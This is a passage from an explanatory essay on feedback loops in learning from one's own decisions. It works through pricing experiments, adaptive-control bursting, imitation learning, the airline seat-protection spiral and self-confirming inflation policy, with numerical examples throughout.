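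Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show how often this can happen away from any limit. In one of their applications, a physician knows how patients respond to the standard dose of a drug and wants to learn the effect of departing from it. In their simulation, each unit of departure changed the response by 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The rule set the departure equal to the estimated effect minus 1. When the estimate was close to 1, the departure was close to zero, so the results carried almost no information about the effect. In about 20% of 2,000 runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 10,000 periods.

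Such a rule can settle on a wrong estimate even when the true effect keeps changing. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true effect move slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, in 20% of runs the estimate still settled at 1. Their remedy is to limit how many past results the rule uses and to adjust that number over time. Estimates from fewer results are noisier, so the decisions keep varying without anyone planning experiments.

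### Why engineers keep the input moving

An adaptive controller estimates how a system works while controlling it. The one described in *Self tuning regulators* (1975) acts at each step as if its latest estimate were true. When it works well, it holds the system steady, and steady operation produces little new information.

Suppose a heater has to keep a room 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. Each hour, the room keeps half of its extra warmth, and each unit of heating adds one degree, so ten units an hour maintain the difference. But a model in which the room keeps 80% of its extra warmth and each unit adds only 0.4 degrees fits equally well, because 0.8 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 is also 20. As long as the heating and the temperature difference stay constant, you cannot tell from the records which model is right, and small measurement errors can slowly push the estimates from the true numbers to the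 false ones.

Then a draught cools the room to 19. With the true numbers, the controller would supply 10.5 units and return the room to exactly 20. With the false numbers, it supplies 12, and the temperature rises to 21.5. It then supplies 7, and the temperature falls to 17.75. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

The violent swings finally provide varied data, so the estimates return to roughly the right values and the room becomes steady again. The drift can then start over. Engineers call these episodes *bursting*, and Brian Anderson analysed them in *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985). *Persistent excitation* means that the input keeps varying enough to determine every number the controller estimates. One way to achieve it is *dithering*, or adding small random changes to the input.

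Unlike the bakery's trap, this failure eventually becomes obvious, though perhaps only when a disturbance requires the controller to respond. A long calm period is therefore no evidence that the estimates are right.

### How much variation is enough

Pricing research measures a pricing rule by its total loss over *T* periods, compared with charging the best price from the start. A rule that gets stuck at a wrong price loses a constant amount per period, so its total loss grows in proportion to *T*. The total loss also grows in proportion to *T* for a rule that uses a fixed share of periods for tests, because it keeps losing money on tests after it has learned enough.

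Keskin and Zeevi prove that when demand is a straight line with unknown height and slope, no rule can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √*T*. A rough calculation for the bakery shows where the square root comes from. Let *J* be the sum of the squared differences between the bakery's prices and their average, the quantity called Sxx in the first view.

- With true demand of 60 − 2*p*, a price *d* euros away from €15 loses 2*d*² a day. If the average price is about right, the tests therefore lose about 2*J* euros in total.
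- With a scatter of 2 cakes, the slope has a standard error of 2/√*J*. If the bakery knows its sales near €15 well, an error of 0.1 in the slope moves its chosen price by about €0.38. The typical price error is then about 7.5/√*J* euros, which costs about 113/*J* euros a day.

The total over *T* days is about 2*J* + 113*T*/*J*. It is lowest when the two parts are equal, at *J* = 7.5√*T*, where it is about 30√*T* euros. That is €300 over 100 days (€3 a day) and €3,000 over 10,000 days (€0.30 a day). The bakery should keep testing for as long as it operates, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

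Keskin and Zeevi turn this into two conditions. The sum *J* must grow at least in proportion to √*t*, where *t* is the number of periods so far, and the squared departures from the best-looking price must add up to no more than a multiple of √*t*. Any rule that meets both conditions loses at most a multiple of √*T* × log *T* over *T* periods, which is close to the minimum. In their simulations, a rule that kept *J* growing like √*t* had a loss that grew like √*T*. The loss grew faster both with too little testing (like *T*^0.64 when *J* grew like *t*^¼) and with too much (like *T*^0.70 when *J* grew like *t*^¾).

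Under den Boer and Zwart's rule, the seller charges the best-looking price unless it is too close to the average of all past prices. If it is, the seller charges the best-looking price outside a "taboo interval" around that average. The interval shrinks over time. With one natural setting, the bakery would have to stay at least 22 cents from its average price after 100 days and 7 cents after 10,000. In simulations with six kinds of demand, the rule lost between 2.3% and 18.5% of the best possible revenue over the first 10 periods, and between 0.2% and 5.0% over 1,000.

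A seller who already knows demand at one price loses much less revenue while learning. Keskin and Zeevi give the example of banks, which often keep the interest rate on a loan product unchanged for long periods. If the bakery has sold 40 cakes a day at €10 for years, sales on any day at another price give information about the slope, even if that price is the best one. The minimum loss then grows only like log *T*, provided that the old price isn't itself the best one. But the owner still has to change the price to learn the slope. An owner who knows that sales are 40 at €10 and believes that the slope is −4 will keep charging €10, because it appears to be the best price.

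With several products, the direction of the price changes also matters. If the bakery always raises the prices of bread and cakes together by the same amount, it learns what happens when both go up but not what each price does separately. Keskin and Zeevi's rule for this case therefore varies the prices in as many independent directions as there are products.

Sellers can also learn more from each test by using a second signal that moves with demand, as in *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026). For instance, the bakery could count the people who walk past and adjust each day's sales for an unusually busy or quiet street. If the count has a correlation of 0.8 with sales, this removes 64% of the variance, so the bakery needs only about a third as many test days. But the bakery has to know the average count, and repeating the test doesn't remove an error in that average.

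### Finding the best price with the wrong line

These results assume that demand has the form the seller thinks it has. Besbes and Zeevi (2015), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, asked what happens when a seller fits a straight line to demand that is really a curve. Their seller works in rounds:

1. Charge the current best-looking price for a number of periods, then a slightly different price for equally many.
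2. Fit a line to the data from this round only.
3. Take the price that is best according to the line and start the next round there, with a smaller difference between the two prices and more periods at each.

Suppose the bakery's true demand is 100*e*^(−*p*/10), which falls by roughly 10% for each extra euro. The best price is €10. If the bakery starts at €16, it sells about 20 cakes, and two nearby prices give a slope of about −2. The fitted line puts the best price at €13. The next rounds give €11.50, €10.75 and €10.38, and each round halves the distance to €10.

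The line describes demand poorly as a whole, but it only needs to be accurate near the current price. If sales at the current price *p* are *q* and fall by *b* per euro, the line's best price is *p*/2 + *q*/(2*b*). This equals *p* only when *q* = *bp*, which is when a small price rise would lose as much from fewer sales as it gained on the remaining ones. The best price on the true curve meets the same condition. The process can therefore stop only at the true best price, as long as *q* and *b* describe true demand near *p*.

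Besbes and Zeevi prove that the price converges to the best one under certain conditions. Demand must stay the same over time, fall smoothly as the price rises, and have a single best price inside the permitted range. Random scatter in demand must rarely be extreme, and the price difference must shrink slowly enough that the scatter doesn't hide its effect. Demand also must not curve too sharply, meaning that *q*|*q*″|/(2*q*′²) must be below 1 at every permitted price, where *q* is demand, *q*′ is its slope and *q*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. With suitable settings, the total loss is at most a multiple of √*T* × (log *T*)², which is not much worse than for a seller who knows the true form of the demand curve.

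The demand curve 60 − 2*p* − 0.5(*p* − 10)² from the first view exceeds the limit on curvature. The best price there is about €11.26, but a bakery that starts at €11.50 would move to about €10.90, €12.00, €10.20 and €14.00, getting further from the best price each time. Changing the price by only half the amount calculated from the line at each step would make it converge on the best price, but the owner would have to recognise the problem first.

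Two other changes can ruin the result:

- **Fixing one of the line's two numbers.** Suppose demand is 100*e*^(−*p*/10) again, but the owner is sure that the line starts at 60 cakes and estimates only the slope. If the price settles, it does so where the bakery sells half of 60, at about €12 instead of €10. In other cases the price can swing forever, and the seller may wrongly conclude that demand keeps changing.
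- **Keeping all the old data.** In one of Besbes and Zeevi's simulations, the best price was 2 and the seller started at 4.5. When the seller refitted on everything, the most common price after 10,000 periods was 2.75, because the early records still affected the slope. When the seller used only the latest round, prices varied more but centred on 2.

Old data did less harm in a broader test, in which the seller kept every record and faced 500 random demand curves of each kind. After 1,000 periods, the seller had earned 80% to 97% of the best possible revenue when demand was curved, and 87% to 95% when it was a straight line.

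The theorem covers one price and unchanging demand. Many sellers must also account for customers' characteristics or the state of the economy. Nambiar, Wang and Simchi-Levi, in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, warn that a wrong model of demand in such settings can give biased estimates that more data do not correct. Small experiments make a simple model more useful, but its form still matters.

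### When to check the mail

Gwern Branwen's essay *When Should I Check The Mail?* describes an everyday case of the same choice. Branwen wanted to know when the mail arrived, because the mailbox was more than 110 metres away and the walk was unpleasant in the summer heat. Each visit showed only whether the mail had already come, not when.

Gwern recorded 77 visits between June and September 2015, mostly between 10 a.m. and noon. A mix of "not yet" and "already there" results around the same time quickly narrows down the average, even though each result alone seems to give little information. The estimated average was 10:58, with a 95% interval from about 10:49 to 11:07. The time on any particular day remained much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 10:02 to 11:53.

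To learn the average delivery time, the best time to visit is near 10:58, when the chance of finding mail is about 50% and the result is hardest to predict. But half of those walks would be wasted. Someone who mainly wants the mail might go at about 11:34, when the chance is about 90%. If delivery times follow a bell curve with a known spread, a visit then gives about half as much information about the average as one at 10:58. If the spread is unknown, the later visit also helps to estimate it, which a visit at exactly the average time can't do. So learning more and using what is already known only partly conflict.

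Gwern sets out several ways to decide when to check the mail. A *loss function*, which assigns a loss to wasted walks and late mail, can be used to find the best time given current knowledge. One can also estimate how much another observation would improve future choices, and stop experimenting when the improvement no longer justifies the walk. *Thompson sampling* never stops experimenting completely. Each day, it picks one plausible set of delivery times at random, in proportion to how likely it is given the data, and chooses the time that would be best if that set were true. As the estimates become more certain, the chosen times vary less. Continuing to experiment can be worthwhile because delivery times may change, as they apparently did in Gwern's data when the route or the carrier changed.

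### Letting the learner make mistakes

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. It may do well in the situations that the expert's records cover, but a small mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. If a program has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and can't recover from one, it will spend about 37 of its first 100 steps in error on average, compared with one if it could recover immediately.

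*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, was an early and influential solution. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The program first learns from the expert's records. It then acts, and its mistakes lead it into new situations. The expert gives the right action for each one, and the developers add these answers to the data, refit and repeat. In a kart-racing game, more recordings of good driving did not help, because the laps were so alike that they contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program stayed on the track.

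Language model developers now use a similar method. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines Lab, describes training a small model by having it write its own answers while a stronger model scores every word or word fragment. The small model therefore gets corrections in the situations its own choices create.

When actions lead outside the fitted range, DAgger collects data there. But it requires an expert who knows the right answer in those cases, and the bakery has nobody to ask how many cakes it would sell at €15.

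### Objections to experimenting

**Limits on experiments.** Small price changes near the best price lose little money, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from that price. Yes-or-no decisions can't be varied slightly in this way. A bank that tests its lending threshold has to make whole loans, and a borrower who defaults may suffer more than the bank. In medicine, the usual standard is to randomise only with patients' consent and when experts are truly unsure which treatment is better, which rules out many informative tests. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang note in *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation* that even in ordinary retailing, business constraints often limit how much sellers can experiment with prices. Accidental variation, like the hotel managers' delays, is valuable because deliberate experiments are so often limited.

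**Actions that cannot be undone.** The pricing results assume that a bad price costs only that period's revenue. For the owner with two candidate lines, a one-day test at €15 gains about €1,770 over the next 100 days. But if the test had a 5% chance of driving customers away for good, the expected loss over the same period would be about €2,160. A decision maker who can't rule out such an outcome has good reason to follow the first view and take smaller steps.

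**Brief trials.** As with the households that received a payment for only two years, a short test may not show how people respond to a lasting rule, and more data from the same kind of test won't help. Suppose the bakery's lasting demand is 60 − 2*p*, but customers respond twice as strongly to brief changes, because they buy early on cheap days and wait on expensive ones. The owner starts at the best price, €15, and tests nearby prices for a day at a time. These tests give a slope of −4 instead of −2, so the owner lowers the price to €11.25. Repeating this gives €10.31, then €10.08, and eventually €10. There the owner believes that demand is 80 − 4*p*, expects to sell 40 cakes and sells 40. The bakery is back in the original trap, and this time the owner's experiments support the wrong slope. To avoid this, the owner would have to hold each test price until customers had adjusted to it, which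 would make every experiment slower and more expensive.

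## Does refitting a wrong model improve it? The case of airline seats

More data normally helps even a misspecified model. But when the model's own decisions produce the data, refitting may make later decisions better or worse. Airline seat sales are a well-studied case in which it can make them worse.

### How many seats to hold back

In the early 1980s, new US airlines such as PeopleExpress charged 50% to 70% less than the established ones. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) describes how American Airlines responded. Filling an empty seat costs almost nothing, so American could match the low fares on seats it would not otherwise have sold. To stop business travellers from buying these tickets, it made them non-refundable and required customers to book 30 days ahead and stay at least seven days. It also limited the number of cheap seats on each flight.

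Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published a rule for setting such a limit in 1972. Suppose there is a high fare *f*₁ and a low fare *f*₂, and people who want the low fare book first. When *x* seats are left and somebody asks for a cheap one, the airline can take *f*₂ now or hold the seat. It will fill all *x* seats at the high fare only if at least *x* high-fare customers come later. If *D* is the number who come, holding the seat is worth *f*₁ × P(*D* ≥ *x*) on average. The airline should therefore sell cheaply only if

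*f*₂ ≥ *f*₁ × P(*D* ≥ *x*)

The probability falls as *x* rises, so the airline should sell cheap seats while many are left and stop at some point. The number of seats left at that point is the *protection level*. If we treat demand as continuous, it is the number *y* for which both choices are worth the same:

P(*D* > *y*) = *f*₂/*f*₁

Demand then stays at or below *y* with probability 1 − *f*₂/*f*₁, so *y* is the 1 − *f*₂/*f*₁ quantile of high-fare demand. This is *Littlewood's rule*. Suppose high-fare demand follows a bell curve with mean 40 and standard deviation 10. If the fares are €400 and €100, the airline should protect the 75% quantile, about 47 seats. If the low fare is €280 instead, it should protect the 30% quantile, about 35 seats.

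The rule assumes that demand for high fares does not depend on whether cheap seats are available. Van Ryzin and Talluri acknowledge that this isn't really true, because some people who would pay the high fare also qualify for the low one. Even so, American estimated that managing its seats and fares with such methods brought in an extra $1.4 billion over three years from about 1988. A wrong model can be far better than none, and American's ticket restrictions limited the error in this one. The assumption became harder to defend when low-cost airlines began selling tickets with few restrictions.

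### The spiral

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, studied what happens when some customers are flexible, meaning that they will pay the high fare but take the low one if they can get it. If the airline refits its estimate of high-fare demand after each flight, the process can run as follows:

1. The airline offers some cheap seats, and flexible customers buy them.
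2. Recorded high-fare sales are therefore lower than the number of people who would have paid the high fare.
3. The airline lowers its estimate of high-fare demand.
4. Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats on the next flight, so more flexible customers find a cheap one.

Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, works through a case based on their paper. A plane has 60 seats, the fares are 400 and 100, and exactly 50 customers want each flight, all of them flexible. The best policy is to protect all 60 seats for the 400 fare, so that everyone pays 400. The airline starts with this policy. After each flight, it resets the number of protected seats to the 75% quantile of the high-fare demand it has recorded so far.

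| Flights | Seats protected | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| From 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The spiral starts because there are only 50 customers for 60 seats. After the first flight, the airline protects only 50 seats and offers the other ten cheaply, and ten customers take them. Each later stage lasts about four times as long as the one before, because the protection level drops only when three quarters of all the records are at the lower figure. Old data slow the spiral but don't stop it. If the airline used only data from the latest flight, it would reach the lowest revenue on the sixth flight instead of the 257th.

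In the end, the airline correctly predicts that it will sell no high-fare tickets, even though every customer would have paid four times as much.

### From a mediocre answer to the worst one

An earlier conference paper by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), also called *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, compared refitting the wrong model with leaving it alone. In their example, a plane has 100 seats, the fares are 1 and 0.7, and bookings are open for 100 units of time. Customers arrive at random at an average rate of 1.5 per unit. In the first third of the booking period they will pay only the low fare, in the middle third they will pay either fare, and in the last third they want only high-fare tickets. On average, 50 customers of each kind arrive.

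The airline's model leaves out the flexible customers. In the model, low-fare customers arrive in the first half of the period and high-fare customers in the second, both at a rate of 1.5, for an average of 75 each. Littlewood's rule then protects 70 seats, but the best level is 95.

The researchers then let the airline adjust its protection level after each flight based on its high-fare sales. In all ten simulated runs they show, the level fell from 100 over about 2,000 flights to the worst possible value, at which the airline protects no seats.

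The arrival rates give an expected revenue of about 96.5 per flight with 95 protected seats, 91 with 70 and 71 with none. Using the original wrong model would therefore have lost about 6% of the best possible revenue, and refitting it raised the loss to about 26%.

The airline could have made a good decision with a model of this form. On average, 100 customers were willing to pay the high fare. If the airline had used 100 as its estimate instead of 75, Littlewood's rule would have protected exactly 95 seats. Refitting lowered the estimate instead.

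### When protection levels fall, rise or settle

The spiral doesn't always go down. In the simplest case from the 2006 paper, as Eijken restates it, all customers are flexible and the same number *d* want every flight. The plane has *c* seats, and the airline protects *L* of them. The first *c* − *L* customers buy cheap tickets. Suppose the airline records everyone else as high-fare demand, including people for whom it has no seat. The recorded demand is then

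*d* − (*c* − *L*) = *L* + (*d* − *c*)

If there are fewer customers than seats, recorded demand is below the current protection level, so the level falls until it reaches zero. If there are more customers than seats, the level rises until the airline protects the whole plane. If the two numbers are equal, recorded demand matches any starting level up to *c*, so the level never changes.

When demand varies, the ratio of the fares can decide the outcome. Suppose recorded high-fare demand follows a bell curve centred on the current protection level. This is roughly what happens if all customers are flexible and their average number equals the number of seats on the plane. If the low fare is more than half the high fare, Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats than the average recorded demand. The next records centre on this lower protection level, and the rule lowers it again.

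With fares of 1 and 0.7, the rule sets the protection level 0.52 standard deviations below the mean. If the airline averages all its records, the level drops after flight *k* by an average of 0.52/*k* standard deviations. These drops get smaller, but their sum grows without limit. With a standard deviation of 10 seats, the expected total drop is 27 seats after 100 flights and 51 after 10,000.

If the low fare is less than half the high fare, the level rises instead. If it is exactly half, the level settles at a value that depends on chance. For an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones, the threshold is 1/*e* (about 37%) of the high fare. Eijken notes that low fares above these thresholds are realistic.

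Eijken also simulated a more varied market with 100 seats and an average of 100 customers, half of them flexible. With fares of 1 and 0.7, the best protection level was about 58. The airline started at that level, but the level fell under all three forecasting methods tested. With the worst method, revenue fell by about 7% in fewer than five flights. Refitting can therefore reduce revenue quickly, especially when there are few old records to slow the change.

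### Why counting the people turned away may not help

An airline that has sold all its seats in a fare class doesn't see how many more people wanted one. Many airlines therefore estimate the missing demand, a step called *unconstraining*. Unconstraining addresses the cause of a similar spiral in shops. A shop that runs out of a product sells less of it than customers wanted. If the shop uses those sales as its forecast, it orders less and runs out more often, as *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) demonstrates.

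But when a flexible customer buys a cheap ticket, the airline records a low-fare sale and can't tell from it that the customer would have paid more. In Eijken's example the plane never sells out, so there are no missing customers to correct for.

In the 100-seat example, about 150 people wanted each flight, but the airline looked only at its sales. Counting all of them would have helped. With 95 seats protected, customers who will pay only the low fare take the five low-fare seats before any flexible customer arrives. The airline would then have counted an average of 100 people willing to pay the high fare, and Littlewood's rule would have kept protecting 95 seats.

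This works only because of the order in which people book. Suppose the same flexible customers book first. With 95 protected seats, they buy the five cheap seats, so even a full count of high-fare customers averages only 95, and the rule protects 90. With 90 protected seats, the average falls to 90, and the rule protects 85. The number of protected seats keeps falling until it settles a little below 50, where revenue is about 83, compared with 96 if the airline protects every seat. Kleywegt and colleagues make the general point that high-fare demand is not well defined here, because what customers buy depends on what the airline offers.

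### Modelling the choice among fares

A more direct solution is to model what customers choose from each set of fares. *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 2001) replaces the demand for each fare with the probability that an arriving customer buys it, given the fares on offer. In the paper's example, an unrestricted ticket costs $800. The airline can add a $500 ticket that customers must buy 21 days ahead, or a $450 ticket that also requires a Saturday night stay.

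| Fares on offer | Buy the $800 ticket | Buy the cheaper ticket | Revenue per arriving customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 only | 30% | – | $240 |
| $800 and $500 | 10% | 40% | $280 |
| $800 and $450 | 30% | 50% | $465 |

Some business travellers can book 21 days ahead, so offering the $500 ticket cuts sales at $800 by two thirds. None of them can stay over Saturday, so offering the $450 ticket doesn't reduce those sales. An airline that recorded only sales at $800 would conclude that demand for the $800 ticket was 10% when the $500 ticket was on offer and 30% when the $450 ticket was. The choice model produces both figures from the same set of customers.

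This applies the second view, because the airline relies on customers' preferences staying the same when it changes the fares on offer. Talluri and van Ryzin assume that choices depend only on the fares available at the time of purchase, but if customers learn that cheap seats often reappear and start waiting for them, the estimated probabilities will change.

Estimating the probabilities is also difficult, because most airlines see only purchases. An hour without a sale may mean that nobody came or that somebody looked and left. Talluri and van Ryzin estimate the probability that a customer came in each period without a sale, refit the choice model and the arrival rate using those estimates, and repeat.

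A choice model can also have the wrong form. *Demand Estimation from Sales Transaction Data* (2020) shows that a standard choice model cannot fit records in which everybody buys the cheapest available ticket, and its estimates grow without limit. Adding a separate term for the cheapest fare solves this problem.

A simpler correction keeps Littlewood's approach but adds a probability that customers will pay more when the low fare is gone. In Eijken's simulations, this weakened the spiral but did not eliminate it.

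### Evidence from real airlines

The evidence for the spiral itself is mostly mathematics and simulation. Kleywegt and colleagues say some practitioners know of the effect, but a direct test would require an airline to keep refitting its model without human correction and accept the losses.

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study from inside a real airline. It uses two years of data from a large US airline, covering about 300,000 flights on 470 routes, along with the airline's forecasts and pricing program. The conditions for a spiral were present because the airline's demand models ignored all substitution between tickets, even though 91% of customers bought the lowest fare available.

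The airline's analysts knew that the program tended to set prices too low, so they raised its demand forecasts to compensate. On average, the forecasts were 15% above actual bookings. The gap shrank from nearly 25% well before departure to 8% close to it. Without the adjustment, the program could have defaulted to the lowest listed fares. According to the airline's demand models, charging more than those fares would have brought in more revenue in 98% of cases. With the analysts' changes, a higher price would have brought in more revenue on 38% of flights.

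This doesn't show that a spiral occurred, because the program also didn't account for the airline's other flights or its own later price changes, and both omissions lower prices even without refitting. Still, the study suggests why outsiders rarely see a full spiral, since employees who notice that prices are too low can intervene long before the airline stops protecting seats.

Evidence on the benefits of choice models is also indirect. In *Choice-Based Revenue Management*, Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010) fitted a choice model to a major US airline's bookings between New York and Florida. In simulations, protection levels that allowed for customers' choices raised average revenue by 1.4% to 5.3%, though some of the uncertainty ranges included zero. The simulated customers behaved according to the fitted model, so these gains depend on the model being right.

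*Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still treats the assumption of independent fare classes as the main weakness of the classical models, and proposes alternatives that could prevent the spiral. Other new work still feeds demand forecasts into protection rules, as *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) does for premium cabins.

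### Why refitting can work for prices

Besbes and Zeevi's seller also refits a wrong model on data from its own decisions, but ends up charging the best price. *Learning Underspecified Models* (2022) reaches a similar result for a seller whose straight-line demand curves may be badly wrong.

Whether refitting helps depends mostly on whether the data show how results respond to the decision. Besbes and Zeevi's seller learns this by testing two nearby prices in every round. The airline records high-fare sales at its current protection level and treats them as a fixed fact about customers. It never estimates how those sales would change if it protected more seats.

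So a protection level can settle at any level where recorded sales match the forecast, even the worst one, whereas the seller's price can settle only at the best price.

Refitting can go wrong for prices too if the model leaves out something that moves with them. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies competing firms that each fit a demand line to their own prices and sales, ignoring their rivals' prices. Suppose the bakery sells 60 − 4*p* + 2*r* cakes, where *p* is its own price and *r* is the café's, and the café's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. If the café stays at €10, the bakery sells 80 − 4*p* cakes and earns the most at €10. The café also earns the most at €10 when the bakery charges €10, so that is the competitive price. But if the two prices always move together and stay equal, the bakery's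 records follow the line 60 − 2*p*, and the best price appears to be €15, which is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

Baek and colleagues prove that such a link between prices can arise without any agreement. The firms they study first set prices independently at random, then refit their models each period and choose the price that looks best. If the initial prices are similar enough and all on the same side of the competitive price, later prices move together and settle above the competitive price. Simulations based on the Boston rental market gave similar results. The wrong model benefits these firms and harms their customers. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) finds that firms reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting and include every rival's price in their models, provided that their own prices affect their sales strongly enough.

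An airline could adopt the pricing method by varying its protection level and comparing total revenue. In Eijken's example, it would earn 14,000 per flight with 40 protected seats and 17,000 with 50, so it would learn to protect more without knowing anything about flexible customers. But if it started after the spiral was complete, a small test would show no difference. With zero or five protected seats, all 50 customers still find a cheap ticket, and revenue is 5,000 either way. The airline would have to protect more than ten seats to discover that anyone would pay the high fare.

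## Can a wrong model fit the data that its own use produces? The case of inflation policy

When the airline's spiral is complete, its forecasts are accurate and its revenue is as low as it can get. The American economist Thomas Sargent has argued that a government can end up in a similar position with inflation by fitting a model of inflation and unemployment, acting on it and refitting it. In his theory, the government can also get out of that position by refitting.

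### The Phillips curve

A *Phillips curve* is a relation in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. In 1960, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found one in US data. *The conquest of American inflation* (Sargent and Söderström, 2000), a summary of Sargent's book of the same name, describes the advice that followed, which was that the government should accept higher inflation in return for lower unemployment. Many economists and policymakers agreed. But Samuelson and Solow had warned that the curve would probably not keep its shape in the longer run (QuantEcon's online lecture *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*).

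Inflation then rose, but unemployment did not fall on average. In the late 1960s, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman offered an explanation. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms earn, so they hire more people. Once people expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages, and unemployment returns to its *natural rate*. So only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and a government can't surprise people forever.

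If this is right, the curve in the data should shift whenever expectations do. QuantEcon finds that from 1960 to 1983, each extra point of unemployment went with 0.43 points more inflation, the opposite of what a Phillips curve describes, because shifts in the curve outweighed movements along it. Each extra point went with 0.13 points more inflation from 1984 to 2007, and with 0.40 points less since 2008. The inverse relation does appear in the earliest period if we look only at fluctuations lasting two to seven years.

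### A wrong model that fits

Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, use a simple version of Sargent's model in which the natural rate is 5% and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point:

*U* = 5 − (π − *e*)

Here *U* is unemployment, π is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expect, all in percent. Small random shocks also affect unemployment. The government chooses a target for inflation and hits it, apart from small random errors. It wants both unemployment and inflation to be low, so it tries to minimise a loss, *U*² + π². People understand how the government behaves, so they expect the inflation it is aiming for.

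The government doesn't know about expectations. It fits a straight line to its records,

*U* = *a* − *b*π

and treats it as a lasting trade-off. To find the best target, it minimises (*a* − *b*π)² + π². Setting the derivative to zero gives −2*b*(*a* − *b*π) + 2π = 0, so

π = *ab*/(1 + *b*²)

Suppose that inflation has been close to zero for years and people expect zero. The only variation in the records comes from the random errors in hitting the target, which are unexpected and therefore do affect unemployment. The fitted line is *U* = 5 − π, so the government chooses 2.5% inflation and predicts 2.5% unemployment. But people expect the 2.5%, and unemployment stays at 5%. The new records scatter around a higher line, *U* = 7.5 − π. If the government refits on the newest records each time, it goes through these steps:

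| | Fitted line | Inflation chosen | Unemployment predicted | Unemployment that results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 5 − π | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 31 |
| First refit | 7.5 − π | 3.75% | 3.75% | 5% | 39 |
| Second refit | 8.75 − π | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5% | 44 |
| Where it settles | 10 − π | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50 |

Each refit makes the prediction more accurate and the outcome worse. At 5% inflation, the government's line fits the data as well as any line could, and its slope equals the true effect of unexpected inflation on unemployment. This is a self-confirming equilibrium. With zero inflation, the loss would be only 25, because unemployment would still be 5%, but the line predicts that unemployment would rise to 10%.

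A brief test would not expose the mistake. If the government briefly cut inflation to zero while people still expected 5%, unemployment would rise to 10%, as the line predicts. Like the bakery's one-day price tests, the cut would end before people had adjusted, so the experiment would have to last longer.

The outcome also depends on how the government fits the line. So far, it has predicted unemployment from inflation, but many economists predicted inflation from unemployment. If the random shocks to inflation and unemployment are equally large, the second method gives a line on which one more point of unemployment goes with only half a point less inflation. A government that reads this line as a trade-off believes that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. Inflation then settles at 10% instead of 5%, as in Sargent and Söderström's version of the model. The economy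 and its 5% unemployment rate are the same in both cases.

Correcting the model might not be enough to bring inflation down. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed a government that knows the true relation but chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations. If people expect *e*, its best choice is (5 + *e*)/2, which matches their expectation only at 5%, so inflation ends up at 5% here too. This government knows that zero inflation would be better, but people don't believe a promise of zero because they know it would be tempted to break it. It needs a way to commit itself, such as a law or an independent central bank, while Sargent's government sees no reason to look for one.

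### How the wrong model can lead to the right policy

The government could discover its mistake if its target varied. Suppose half of its records come from periods with a target of 4.7% and half from periods with 5.3%, and that the random errors around the target have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in Cho and colleagues' calculations. People expect each target, so changing it doesn't affect unemployment. Half of the variation in inflation is then expected, so the estimated trade-off is only half a point of unemployment per point of inflation, and the government's best target falls to 3%.

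Lowering the target to 3% adds more variation to the data. With equal numbers of records from the 5% and 3% targets, the estimated trade-off shrinks to 0.08 and the best target falls to about 0.4%. The government still has the wrong model, but it now believes that inflation has almost no effect on unemployment, so it chooses nearly the right policy.

Cho and colleagues call this an *escape*. A government that is content with 5% inflation has no reason to vary its target, but chance can start an escape. For example, inflation may turn out higher than planned in several periods when unrelated shocks raise unemployment. The shocks offset the fall in unemployment that the extra inflation would cause, so the trade-off looks weaker than it is. The government then lowers its target slightly, which sets off the process described above.

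Escapes keep happening only if the government gives recent data more weight than old data. With equal weights, each new record changes the estimates less than the one before, so the estimates settle and inflation stays at 5%. A government that suspects the economy is changing might reduce the weight of every old record by 2% per period, so that roughly the last 50 periods dominate. A short run of unusual shocks can then move its estimates noticeably.

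The same forgetting eventually brings inflation back. After an escape, the target stays near zero and records from the transition lose weight in the estimates. The remaining variation again comes from unexpected errors, so the government rediscovers the short-run trade-off. It fits the line *U* = 5 − π and repeats the sequence in the table.

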